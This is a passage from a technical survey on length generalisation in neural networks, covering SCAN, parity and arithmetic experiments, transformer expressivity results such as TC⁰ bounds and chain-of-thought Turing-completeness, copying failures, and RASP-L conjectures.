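Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of these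 right, averaged over five random starts.

Lake and Baroni tested whether the networks failed only because they stopped too early. When they gave the networks the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2%. Accuracy still fell with length, from 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48, so early stopping explained only some of the errors.

Newman and colleagues also pointed out that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so can't appear in training. The split therefore tests unfamiliar combinations of words as well as greater length. They moved the boundary so that training included some of these phrases, and they also trained networks without an end token. When given the correct length, recurrent networks trained without the end token reached 61% at the original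 boundary and 83% when training went up to 26 actions.

Exact match can conceal how much a model has learned, and their transformers give the clearest example. After training on sequences of up to 40 actions, a transformer that had to end its own answers got 0% of the longer commands right. When the experimenters made it continue to the correct length, it got 97% right, so it had learned almost everything about which actions to produce but nothing usable about when to stop.

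### Large pretrained models

These experiments all depend on knowing the length of the longest training input, which outsiders do not know for most large language models. The training text may include 100-digit sums, worked examples of long addition, and published test problems with their answers. Outside researchers therefore cannot tell which test inputs are longer than any the model saw in training.

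Researchers can generate new problems for each test. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* test problems also appears among *N* training problems, if both sets are drawn at random from *M* equally likely problems: 1 − (1 − *n*/*M*)ᴺ. With 100 test sums and a million training sums, an overlap is practically certain for three-digit numbers, but its chance is about 10⁻³² for 20-digit numbers. Real training text is not a uniform sample, because round numbers and textbook examples recur. New problems rule out stored answers, but the model may still have been trained on many other problems of the same length.

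Testing many lengths shows where accuracy starts to fall, even if the longest training length is unknown. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 100 new sums at every length from one to 100 digits. All the models that worked without running code became much less accurate on longer numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits the way it groups digits in threes, so a test at only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better than the others, but it usually wrote a short program to do the sum, so its score is weak evidence of whether the network itself can add.

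Random relabelling replaces familiar words or symbols with arbitrary ones, so that remembered text is less useful. Zaremba and Sutskever noted that this makes no difference to a network trained from scratch on the new symbols, because every character starts out meaningless to it. Pretrained models, however, can be strongly affected. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) replaced the keywords of a programming language with unfamiliar symbols and supplied the rules for them. GPT-4o-mini then predicted the state of a program correctly only 8.4% of the time, far less often than with the standard keywords. Each symbol took up several tokens, but switching to single-token symbols did not help (7.0%).

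The choice of labels also affects performance. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models performed best with random strings and worst with ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules of the game. A low score after relabelling may therefore reflect trouble with the labels as well as reliance on memory.

### What a pass or a fail supports

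Passing such a test shows that a trained network can handle one kind of input up to the longest length tested. If the network gets all of 1,000 random 60-digit sums right, its error rate on such sums is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That figure does not apply to sums with very long carry chains, which a random sample would hardly ever include, or to 600-digit sums.

A failure on longer inputs is evidence about one trained network, tested with one input format and one scoring rule. If filler tokens, a supplied answer length or better-aligned digits restore accuracy, the failure had a narrower cause than a missing procedure. If the failure persists through these controls and across many random starts, the combination of design and training data probably does not lead to a general procedure. This is weaker evidence about the design alone, since training may rarely find weights that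 would work. In the looped-transformer experiments, the best runs remained accurate on much longer sums than the average run, so someone who had trained a single network could easily have concluded that the design could not handle sums of that length.

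## Whether one fixed network can compute the answer at every length

A task is *representable* by a type of network if some setting of the weights gives the right answer to every input, whether or not training would find that setting. For length generalisation, the same setting has to work at every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that input length is not one of a transformer's parameters, so it makes sense to require this of a single network, although real models have a maximum input size.

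### Recurrent networks and finite memory

Parity is easy to represent in a recurrent network. Let the memory hold two numbers, *a* and *b*, whose sum is the stored bit, and let *x* be the next symbol. The update is

new *a* = max(0, *a* + *b* − *x*), new *b* = max(0, *x* − *a* − *b*).

If the stored bit equals the new symbol, both numbers become 0, and if they differ, one becomes 1. For the input 10110, the stored bit is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 in turn, as in the hand algorithm. The sum of the two numbers is always exactly 0 or 1, so rounding errors cannot build up, and the same weights give the correct answer after ten symbols or ten billion.

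What else a recurrent network can represent depends on its precision, the number of bits in each stored number. In the 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can imitate any Turing machine, but their proof needs unlimited time after the last input symbol. It also needs infinite precision, because it stores a whole stack of symbols in the digits of one number. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, calculated that a 32-bit number could hold only about 15 symbols this way. They instead studied what a network can do with finite precision and one step per input symbol.

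Their test case was a string of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. No machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise such strings at every length, because it has to remember how many *a*'s it has read. The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, can do it with a counter. It updates each memory cell by the rule

new cell = *f* × old cell + *i* × candidate,

where *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. With both at 1, the cell can go up by 1 for each *a* and down by 1 for each *b*, and the string is valid if it ends at 0. The GRU, a similar design, takes a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1 and leaves no room for an unlimited count.

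Training results agreed with this analysis. After training on strings with up to 100 *a*'s, the LSTM was right up to 256. It then began to accept one *b* too many, because its steps up and down were not exactly equal. The GRU already made that mistake at 39 *a*'s, inside the training range. The LSTM's counter is also finite, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones only to about 16.8 million. Counting is also not enough for every task, because a machine that has only counters and takes one step per symbol cannot recognise palindromes.

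### Parity and the shrinking margin

A transformer that answers in one pass has the same number of layers for a long input as for a short one. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that this limits its ability to compute parity. The proof first covers hard attention, a simplification in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such network, one can fix a small share of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the input is. Since parity depends on every bit, the network must fail on some long strings.

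Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. The network's parameters limit the size of the attention scores, so no single position in a long input can receive more than a small share of the attention. Hahn showed that changing one input symbol therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length *n*.

The averaging head described earlier outputs 3/5, or 0.6, on 10110, and would output 0.8 or 0.4 with one more or one fewer 1. In general it outputs *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones, so neighbouring counts differ by only 1/*n*. With 1,000 bits, 500 ones give 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501, and the rest of the network has to turn these into opposite answers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both values round to the same number. The precision needed to distinguish all the counts grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*.

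Hahn's bound on soft attention limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. A network that puts the probability of "odd" at 50.1% for odd strings and 49.9% for even ones is always right. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote out the weights of a two-layer transformer that works this way. Their construction adds a marker in front of the string, numbers the positions from 0, and includes the marker in the length *n*.

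1. A head in the first layer averages the bits, which gives *k*/*n*.
2. The positional encoding at position *i* includes *i*/*n*. The feed-forward network compares this with *k*/*n* and outputs 1/*n* if *i* = *k* and 0 otherwise.
3. The positional encoding also marks each position as odd or even. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if position *k* is odd and negative if it is even.

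For 10110, *n* is 6 and *k* is 3, so only position 3 outputs 1/6. Three is odd, so the answer is 1. The positions serve as the list of possible counts, so the list grows with the input while the weights stay the same.

When *n* is even, the final signal has size 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* sets how strongly the heads weight their attention towards their positions. With *c* = 1, the network gives 10110 a 51.1% probability of being odd. At *n* = 1,000 the probability for an odd string is about 50.00004%. The network made no errors when Chiang and Cholak ran it on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. They could also restore its confidence with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed size. Practical versions add a small constant to avoid division by zero, and with it the confidence still fades on long strings.

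The encoding *i*/*n* is a weakness because a language model that reads from left to right cannot compute it until the input ends. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, avoided this encoding with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary soft attention, no layer normalisation, and positional encodings that do not depend on the input length. They also proved that one layer is never enough. Their proof uses the average number, over all strings, of single-bit changes that would reverse the answer. This number is *n* for parity, but grows only slightly faster than √*n* for a one-layer transformer.

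A transformer can therefore represent parity if its precision may grow with input length, but not if it uses fixed precision throughout and has no positional encodings. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fixed-precision transformer can recognise only patterns definable by statements about which symbols have occurred earlier, and parity cannot be defined that way.

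### Tasks beyond any single pass

Some tasks need more computation than a transformer can do in one pass. In each layer, a transformer compares every position with every earlier one, so one pass over *n* tokens takes a number of operations proportional to *n*². The time hierarchy theorem implies that some solvable tasks need about *n*³ operations however one programs them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no transformer, however large, can represent such a task in a single pass. More layers or longer vectors only multiply the number of operations by a constant, and *n*³ eventually exceeds any constant multiple of *n*².

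This argument does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it has little bearing on ordinary arithmetic, because long addition and schoolbook multiplication take at most about *n*² steps.

A tighter limit comes from how few operations a transformer performs in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers whose precision grows as the logarithm of the input length *n* can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by uniform families of circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose number of gates grows no faster than a power of *n*. Each gate tests whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

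Parity, addition and multiplication are all in TC⁰. Solving a system of linear equations exactly is not, unless TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train also restricts what they can compute, and that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

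These theorems do not give the length at which a network will fail. Hahn notes that, for any chosen maximum length, one can build a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to that length. Longer maximum lengths may require more layers, more heads or larger weights.

### Shortcuts through step-by-step machines

The parity algorithm is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. A transformer could imitate such a machine with one layer per symbol, but it would need 1,000 layers for 1,000 symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer layers are enough.

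The network can combine instructions before applying them to any state. In parity, 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep". Two flips combine into a keep, and a flip and a keep combine into a flip. Three rounds of combining pairs reduce eight instructions to four, then two, then one, which the network applies to the starting state. The number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the length, so if each round took one layer, 30 layers would cover about a billion symbols. Longer inputs would eventually need more layers, but the number grows so slowly that a fixed network's length limit may never matter in practice.

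Many machines allow an even shallower shortcut, whose depth does not grow with input length. It exists whenever the machine can be broken down into counters that wrap around, as a parity counter does after two, and memory cells that new symbols can overwrite. Tracking five items through arbitrary rearrangements is an exception. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it at every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which researchers believe to be different, are the same.

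In the shallow shortcut for parity, attention counts the ones and a feed-forward network then determines whether the count is odd. With the usual activation functions, that feed-forward network needs more units for each larger count, so it amounts to a table of odd and even numbers. Liu and colleagues can therefore give a one-layer solution for parity, using a different network for each maximum length, even though Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no single one-layer network works for all lengths.

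Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 such machines with strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, including the five-item task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. One would expect the same drop from a table of counts with no entries beyond those in training.

### What written steps add

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps gets more forward passes on longer inputs. To compute parity, it can write the running parity after each input bit, so each pass needs only the last bit written and the next bit of the input.

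Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. If that number grows only as the logarithm of *n*, the gain is small. About *n* steps are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, including the five-item tracker, and about *n*² are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it is *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

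In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The difficult part is reading the tape, because the transformer doesn't store the tape itself. It has to work out the machine's current position from all the past moves, then find the last symbol written there.

Attention produces averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth, which complicates the search. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20, then rescaling each pair with layer normalisation. Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 1, so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them. The construction assumes a form of hard attention, precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length, and a slightly non-standard use of layer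 normalisation.

Soft attention makes exact matching harder, because the right token competes with more near misses as the text grows. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of Turing-completeness for soft attention, using a construction that avoids exact matching. Its transformer imitates a counter machine, which can only raise a counter, lower it or test whether it is zero, but can still carry out any computation given enough time. A counter's value is the number of "up" tokens written so far minus the number of "down" tokens, and averaging is well suited to comparing these two totals. The construction is written in C-RASP, a formal language based on counting. To handle arbitrary inputs, the construction also needs positional encodings that depend on the distance between tokens, because counting alone cannot recognise palindromes,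 even with written intermediate steps.

According to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, this construction is slow because the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of Turing-machine steps. Their own version is much faster and works with low precision, but its number of layers and its width have to grow. The table compares four constructions that imitate a Turing machine for *t* steps.

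| Construction | Attention | What has to grow with *t* | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) | Hard | Precision, as log *t* | Proportional to *t* |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) | Soft | Width, as log *t*, and a stored list of positional encodings | Proportional to *t* log *t* |
| Jiang and colleagues | Soft | Precision, in proportion to *t* | Exponential in *t* |
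| Brösamle and Eckstein | Soft | Layers and width, as log *t*; precision, as log log *t* | Proportional to *t* |

None of the four is a network of fixed size and fixed precision that works for every *t*. But some of the growth in size or precision is too slow to matter. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their construction up to a context of about 10³⁸ tokens, far more than any model will process.

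They also tested which resource matters in practice by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles through written trial and error. The models failed once the written text passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer text, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Without any increase in size, models that regularly replaced their written text with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles.

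### Existing weights and trained weights

Representability matters because training can only choose among the settings a network has. If none of them is right at every length, more examples will not produce one that is, and the network needs a different design or more written steps. Proofs about what a network can represent also help to interpret failures. If a one-pass transformer loses track of five items on long inputs, its fixed depth is a plausible cause, but fixed depth does not explain a failure at addition.

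A proof that the right weights exist is weak evidence that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that compute parity, but the transformers they trained did not learn it. The problem remains when a model writes out intermediate steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) stress in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the proofs of Turing completeness establish only that suitable weights exist, not that a model can learn them from a finite set of worked examples.

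## Where trained networks fail on longer inputs

Training often finds weights that work only on short inputs, even when the network could have represented a procedure for every length. The known failures have five main causes: positions that never occurred in training, attention that is spread over too many positions or picks the wrong match, too few layers or steps, rules that fit only short inputs, and errors that build up in a recurrent memory. A single failure can have several of these causes, and the tasks on which the same networks succeed can help explain it.

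### Fifteen tasks and five designs

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string also needs a stack, where the machine can reach only the last item it stored, and duplicating a string needs a tape, where it can reach every item. The researchers therefore trained recurrent networks with a stack or a tape attached, as well as ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers.

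| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversing a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Duplicating a string | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 100% | 50% |
| Binary addition | 50.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 100% | 50% |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0% | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 58.5% | 50% |
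| Sorting a few kinds of symbol | 27.9% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 20% |

These scores are generous because they count the share of correct symbols rather than fully correct outputs, and they come from the best of ten random starts. Even so, most of the failures are close to chance, although the networks had enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly.

An ordinary recurrent network fails at addition when the two numbers arrive one after the other instead of in pairs of digits, because it has to store the whole first number.

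The transformer's results do not follow the hierarchy. It fails at parity, which is on the lowest level, but passes the sorting task, which is on the highest level tested. Sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting how often each one occurs, and both transformers and LSTMs are good at counting.

### Positions that never occurred in training

A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols receives an unfamiliar position signal at the 41st. Delétang and colleagues studied this effect in a transformer that reverses strings. Its first layer's outputs at 50 symbols looked much like those at 40, but at 150 they were completely different, so the later layers received values unlike any in training. The researchers tried five positional encodings, including relative ones, which mark the distance between tokens. None solved the problem, since longer inputs also contain new distances.

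To add two numbers, a network needs positions to pair up digits with the same place value. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training on 10-digit sums did not generalise even to 12 digits, and attributed this to the network's reliance on where digits stood in short sums. Better position signals helped considerably. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), transformers with relative encodings trained on five-digit sums generalised to longer ones, in tests of up to 20 digits. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) marked each digit's place within its number, and networks trained on up to 20 digits then reached as much as 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. This suggests that the earlier networks had found lining up the digits harder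 than carrying.

Marking each digit's place value does not always enable a network to add longer numbers than it was trained on. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) put a place-value label after each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", and trained several sizes of Google's T5 language model to add. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, the models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights all scored zero at 20 digits. Training on up to 30 digits worked better, but the 770-million-weight model still got only 20% to 50% of 60-digit sums right. Increasing the number of training examples from 100,000 to 10 million did not change that range.

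Most of the models had any success only when they were trained on lengths close to the test length. The next table gives exact-match accuracy at 60 digits after training on up to 50 digits.

| Weights in the model | Answer in the usual order | Units written first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

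Yang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that model size and the number of examples often do not determine length generalisation. The results support this for the number of examples but are less clear for model size. The largest model was the only one to succeed in both orders, but the 770-million-weight model did worse than a smaller one.

The low scores for writing the units first are surprising, because that order makes carrying easier. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that a model writing in this order tends to stop at the longest length it saw in training. In the usual order, the first label in the answer gives the answer's length.

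Even then, the model could leave out columns. In one 61-digit answer, a model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the labels correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skipped the next ten, and continued correctly from 10e27 to the units. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same kind of skip across model sizes and training lengths. The model ended its answer in the right place, so a misplaced end token cannot explain these errors.

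### Attention that spreads thin or finds the wrong match

Parity is hard for transformers partly because each symbol's influence shrinks as the input gets longer. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The transformers failed at parity but succeeded at majority, the task of deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros. The proportion of ones is enough for both tasks in principle, but parity depends on its exact value, while majority depends only on whether it exceeds one half.

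Attention also has trouble finding the most recent relevant symbol. In another of these tasks, the network has to determine whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*'s, *b*'s and *e*'s is a *b*. A recurrent network can do this by storing one bit. A transformer has to find the latest *a* or *b* behind any number of *e*'s, and Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on longer strings. This was one of 17 tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. The transformers generalised on 13 of them, while LSTMs had done well on the whole set in earlier experiments.

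Copying fails for a different reason. A transformer often copies by matching. It takes the last few symbols it has written, finds the same symbols in the original, and writes the symbol that follows them. This works if every short stretch of the original is unique. But in 01100111, 011 occurs twice, first followed by 0 and then by 1, so the match does not determine the next symbol. Huang and colleagues' transformers copied longer strings when no symbol occurred twice, but failed when symbols could repeat.

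The alternative is to copy by position, but this is awkward with relative encodings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) that the distance from a symbol in the copy back to its original depends on the length of the string. A network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols therefore never has to look back 100 places for the original in training.

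Wen and colleagues also showed that large language models still have this problem. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, they kept every string at 1,000 symbols, making each one by repeating a short block and then flipping some symbols at random. The more copies of the block were left intact, the less often the models copied the whole string correctly.

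Long runs of one symbol are an extreme case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*Copying Under Repetition*, 2026) found that language models that copy random text almost perfectly can write far too many symbols, or stop early, when the text contains long runs. They proved that some transformers must eventually lose count, including any with limited precision and no positional encoding. The proof concerns the sum inside the attention calculation and assumes that the computer rounds after each addition. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones gets stuck there. Another identical symbol then changes nothing, and the network cannot detect that it should stop.

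Guo and colleagues also trained transformers to copy strings. Those with standard positional encodings failed on long repeated strings even within the training range. Transformers that encoded each position by its remainders after division by several small primes copied almost perfectly beyond the training lengths, up to about 5,005 symbols. Accuracy then dropped sharply on random and moderately repetitive strings. The product of the primes is 5,005, so the remainders repeat after that many positions.

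Copying can also fail without repetition. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. Their accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then dropped abruptly past a length that differed from model to model. The paper attributes this to a limit on how many different long outputs any fixed transformer can produce. A small, constant chance of error at each symbol would have caused a more gradual decline.

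### Too few layers or steps

Some tasks require more steps than the network takes. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, but the recurrent networks in Delétang and colleagues' experiments took only one step per token. Even the network with a tape, which added perfectly, scored only 58.5% on multiplication, so the extra memory did not make up for the missing steps.

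It is less clear how often transformers fail because they have too few layers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compared an ordinary 3-layer transformer with a 60-layer one on binary addition. Both learned to add numbers of fewer than 20 digits but became much less accurate soon beyond that length. If depth were the main obstacle, the 60-layer network should have handled considerably longer numbers than the 3-layer one.

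Looped transformers, which reuse the same three layers, did better. Increasing the number of passes from 10 to 15 and then to 20 extended the range over which they were accurate on average. Twenty passes through three layers take as much computation as one pass through 60 separate layers, so the advantage over the 60-layer network probably came from sharing weights. A shared layer has to be useful at every pass, so it is less free than a separate layer to learn something suited only to short sums.

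### Rules that fit only short inputs

Networks that are equally accurate on short inputs can have learned different rules. Some looped transformers added numbers far longer than those in training, while others failed almost as soon as the numbers exceeded 19 digits. Across training runs, average accuracy on long sums had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points for looped transformers with 20 passes, compared with less than one point for ordinary transformers, which consistently failed. Fixing either the initial weights or the order of the examples did not remove the variation.

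More training can also make a network less accurate on long inputs without making it less accurate on short ones. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, accuracy within the training range always reached 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall. The training step at which it began to fall varied greatly between runs that differed only in the random choice of training sums.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, studied this kind of failure by training eight-layer transformers to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. The networks never received a map as input. They first trained on 10 million random walks across the training and test maps, from which they could learn which points were neighbours. After this stage, their routes never used a blocked connection, but none were shortest routes.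 The networks then trained on shortest routes of up to 20 steps, using only the training map, which had 2,000 points. They wrote each route as a series of compass directions.

The networks transferred well to the test maps, where they found a shortest route more than 90% of the time for routes of up to 20 steps. Success fell to 77.4% for routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53.0% for 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map and the test maps, so unfamiliar places did not cause it. Unfamiliar positions are also an unlikely cause, because the random walks were much longer than the routes.

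Any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a long route is made up of shorter problems that the network could already have solved. Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts of at most 20 steps and tested the parts separately.

| Result | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A single part solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
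| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route solved, among cases with both parts solved | 81.1% | 58.9% |

On the longer routes, the networks failed on about 41% of the routes whose parts they could solve. If they had failed only because long routes contain more chances of a difficult part, they would have solved nearly all of these. Tong and colleagues call this *recursive instability*, meaning that the network has a rule that works on short stretches but cannot keep applying it reliably. One possible explanation is that the network chooses its steps using an internal estimate of the distance left to travel. A small classifier could read this distance from the network's middle and later layers with up to 86% accuracy on routes of up to 20 steps. The shortest-route training never included a distance greater than 20 steps.

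The errors also changed with length. On routes of 10 to 20 steps, 80% of the wrong answers reached the destination by a longer route than necessary. On routes of 40 to 50 steps, 49% of the wrong answers never reached the destination, and 6% contained an impossible move. Counting every valid route as correct raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

Reinforcement learning did not help with the longer routes. The network tried its own routes and received a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. Tong and colleagues applied this method after a brief period of ordinary training and continued for up to 20 passes through the data. It was more stable than continued ordinary training, which soon overfitted, but it never exceeded the best result of ordinary training. The two methods produced almost identical types of error.

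Generating more answers did not remove the failure either. The experimenters sampled ten routes for each problem and chose either the most common or the shortest. This improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell with length in much the same way. Choosing the shortest of ten routes only brought the networks trained by reinforcement up to about the level the other networks reached in one attempt. The networks wrote only the route, so the result does not show whether writing out intermediate steps would have helped.

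The choice of training routes did matter. With a small budget, covering many pairs of points once gave 94% success on new maps, compared with 82% for fewer pairs with up to 32 solutions each. Accuracy still fell with length at every budget. Adding a few routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 steps helped only a little, and adding 80-step routes lowered success. The 32- and 34-step routes extended the training range past 30 steps, so the improvement is not evidence that the network had learned a rule for routes of any length.

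### Drift and lack of room in a recurrent memory

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so it has no position signals that could fail on longer inputs. But each update starts from the result of the last one, so small errors can add up. If a counter moves by 1.001 instead of 1 for each symbol, it is off by half a unit after 500 symbols, enough to make the count ambiguous. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to compare numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s failed this way. Delétang and colleagues gave the same explanation for slight drops in accuracy with length on some tasks that they counted as solved. Parity is less vulnerable because each update can return the memory to one of a few distinct states, and the recurrent networks that Delétang and colleagues trained solved it perfectly.

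A newer design reduces the number of updates through which an error can pass. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) describes a network that approximates a recurrent one by combining parts of the input in parallel. If it combines them in pairs, a string of 500 symbols needs nine rounds instead of 500 successive updates. The network was tested on 21 tasks that need only a fixed number of states, and on 18 of them it had perfect accuracy on longer inputs. On the other three, its accuracy reached at least 99.9% when its training included longer strings.

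Copying exposes a separate limit, because the network's memory has to hold the entire string. This limit also affects *state-space models*, newer recurrent networks that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training but still have a fixed-size memory. *Repeat After Me* (2024) compared them with transformers on copying strings of up to 300 symbols, testing only within the training range. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best state-space models. LSTMs learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of 300 symbols, even when they got credit for each correct symbol. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, attaching a tape to an ordinary recurrent network removed the memory limit. After training on up to 40 symbols, the network duplicated strings of up to 500 without error.

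## When training on short inputs leads to the right procedure

As in Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, more than one rule fits any finite set of examples. A network trained on the parity of every bit string of up to 50 bits may have learned parity, or a rule that gives the parity up to 50 bits and 0 for anything longer. Its output on a 51-bit string therefore depends on which of the possible rules training tends to produce.

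E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967, in a theory of how a learner could infer a language from examples. The examples arrive one at a time without end, and the learner names a rule after each one. It *identifies* the rule *in the limit* if, after some finite number of examples, it names a correct rule and never changes it. One method is to list all the candidate rules and always name the first that fits every example so far. Every wrong rule listed before the correct one eventually fails to fit an example, and the learner drops it for good. No example can contradict the correct rule, so the learner keeps it once it reaches it.

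The method works only if the examples eventually cover every input and include the correct answers. Gold's best-known result is that a learner who receives only valid sentences cannot identify some very simple collections of languages. Most tasks in this field supply the correct answers, so that result does not apply to them, but two other features of Gold's setting do. The learner cannot know when it has finished, and the order of the list matters. If "parity up to 50 bits" comes before parity, the learner stays wrong until a 51-bit string arrives.

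A neural network's design and training make some rules easier to learn than others, even though the network has no explicit list ranking them. Several groups have tried to work out this ranking for transformers.

### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers favour rules that can be written as short programs in a language designed for transformers. They based this language on RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP program works on the whole sequence at once. It can apply one operation at every position, or imitate an attention head by averaging the values at earlier positions that meet some condition. It has no loops or branches, because one pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

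RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only what a transformer can learn. Its numbers are small integers. A program may check which of two positions comes first, or step to the next or previous one, but it may do no other arithmetic on positions. RASP lets a program halve a position, for example, but a transformer would need different positional encodings for different input lengths to do this.

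Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer that fits its training data almost perfectly is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. *Realizability*: one transformer, with the same weights, can produce the correct next token at every input length.
2. *Simplicity*: that solution has a short RASP-L program.
3. *Diversity*: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then goes wrong on other inputs.

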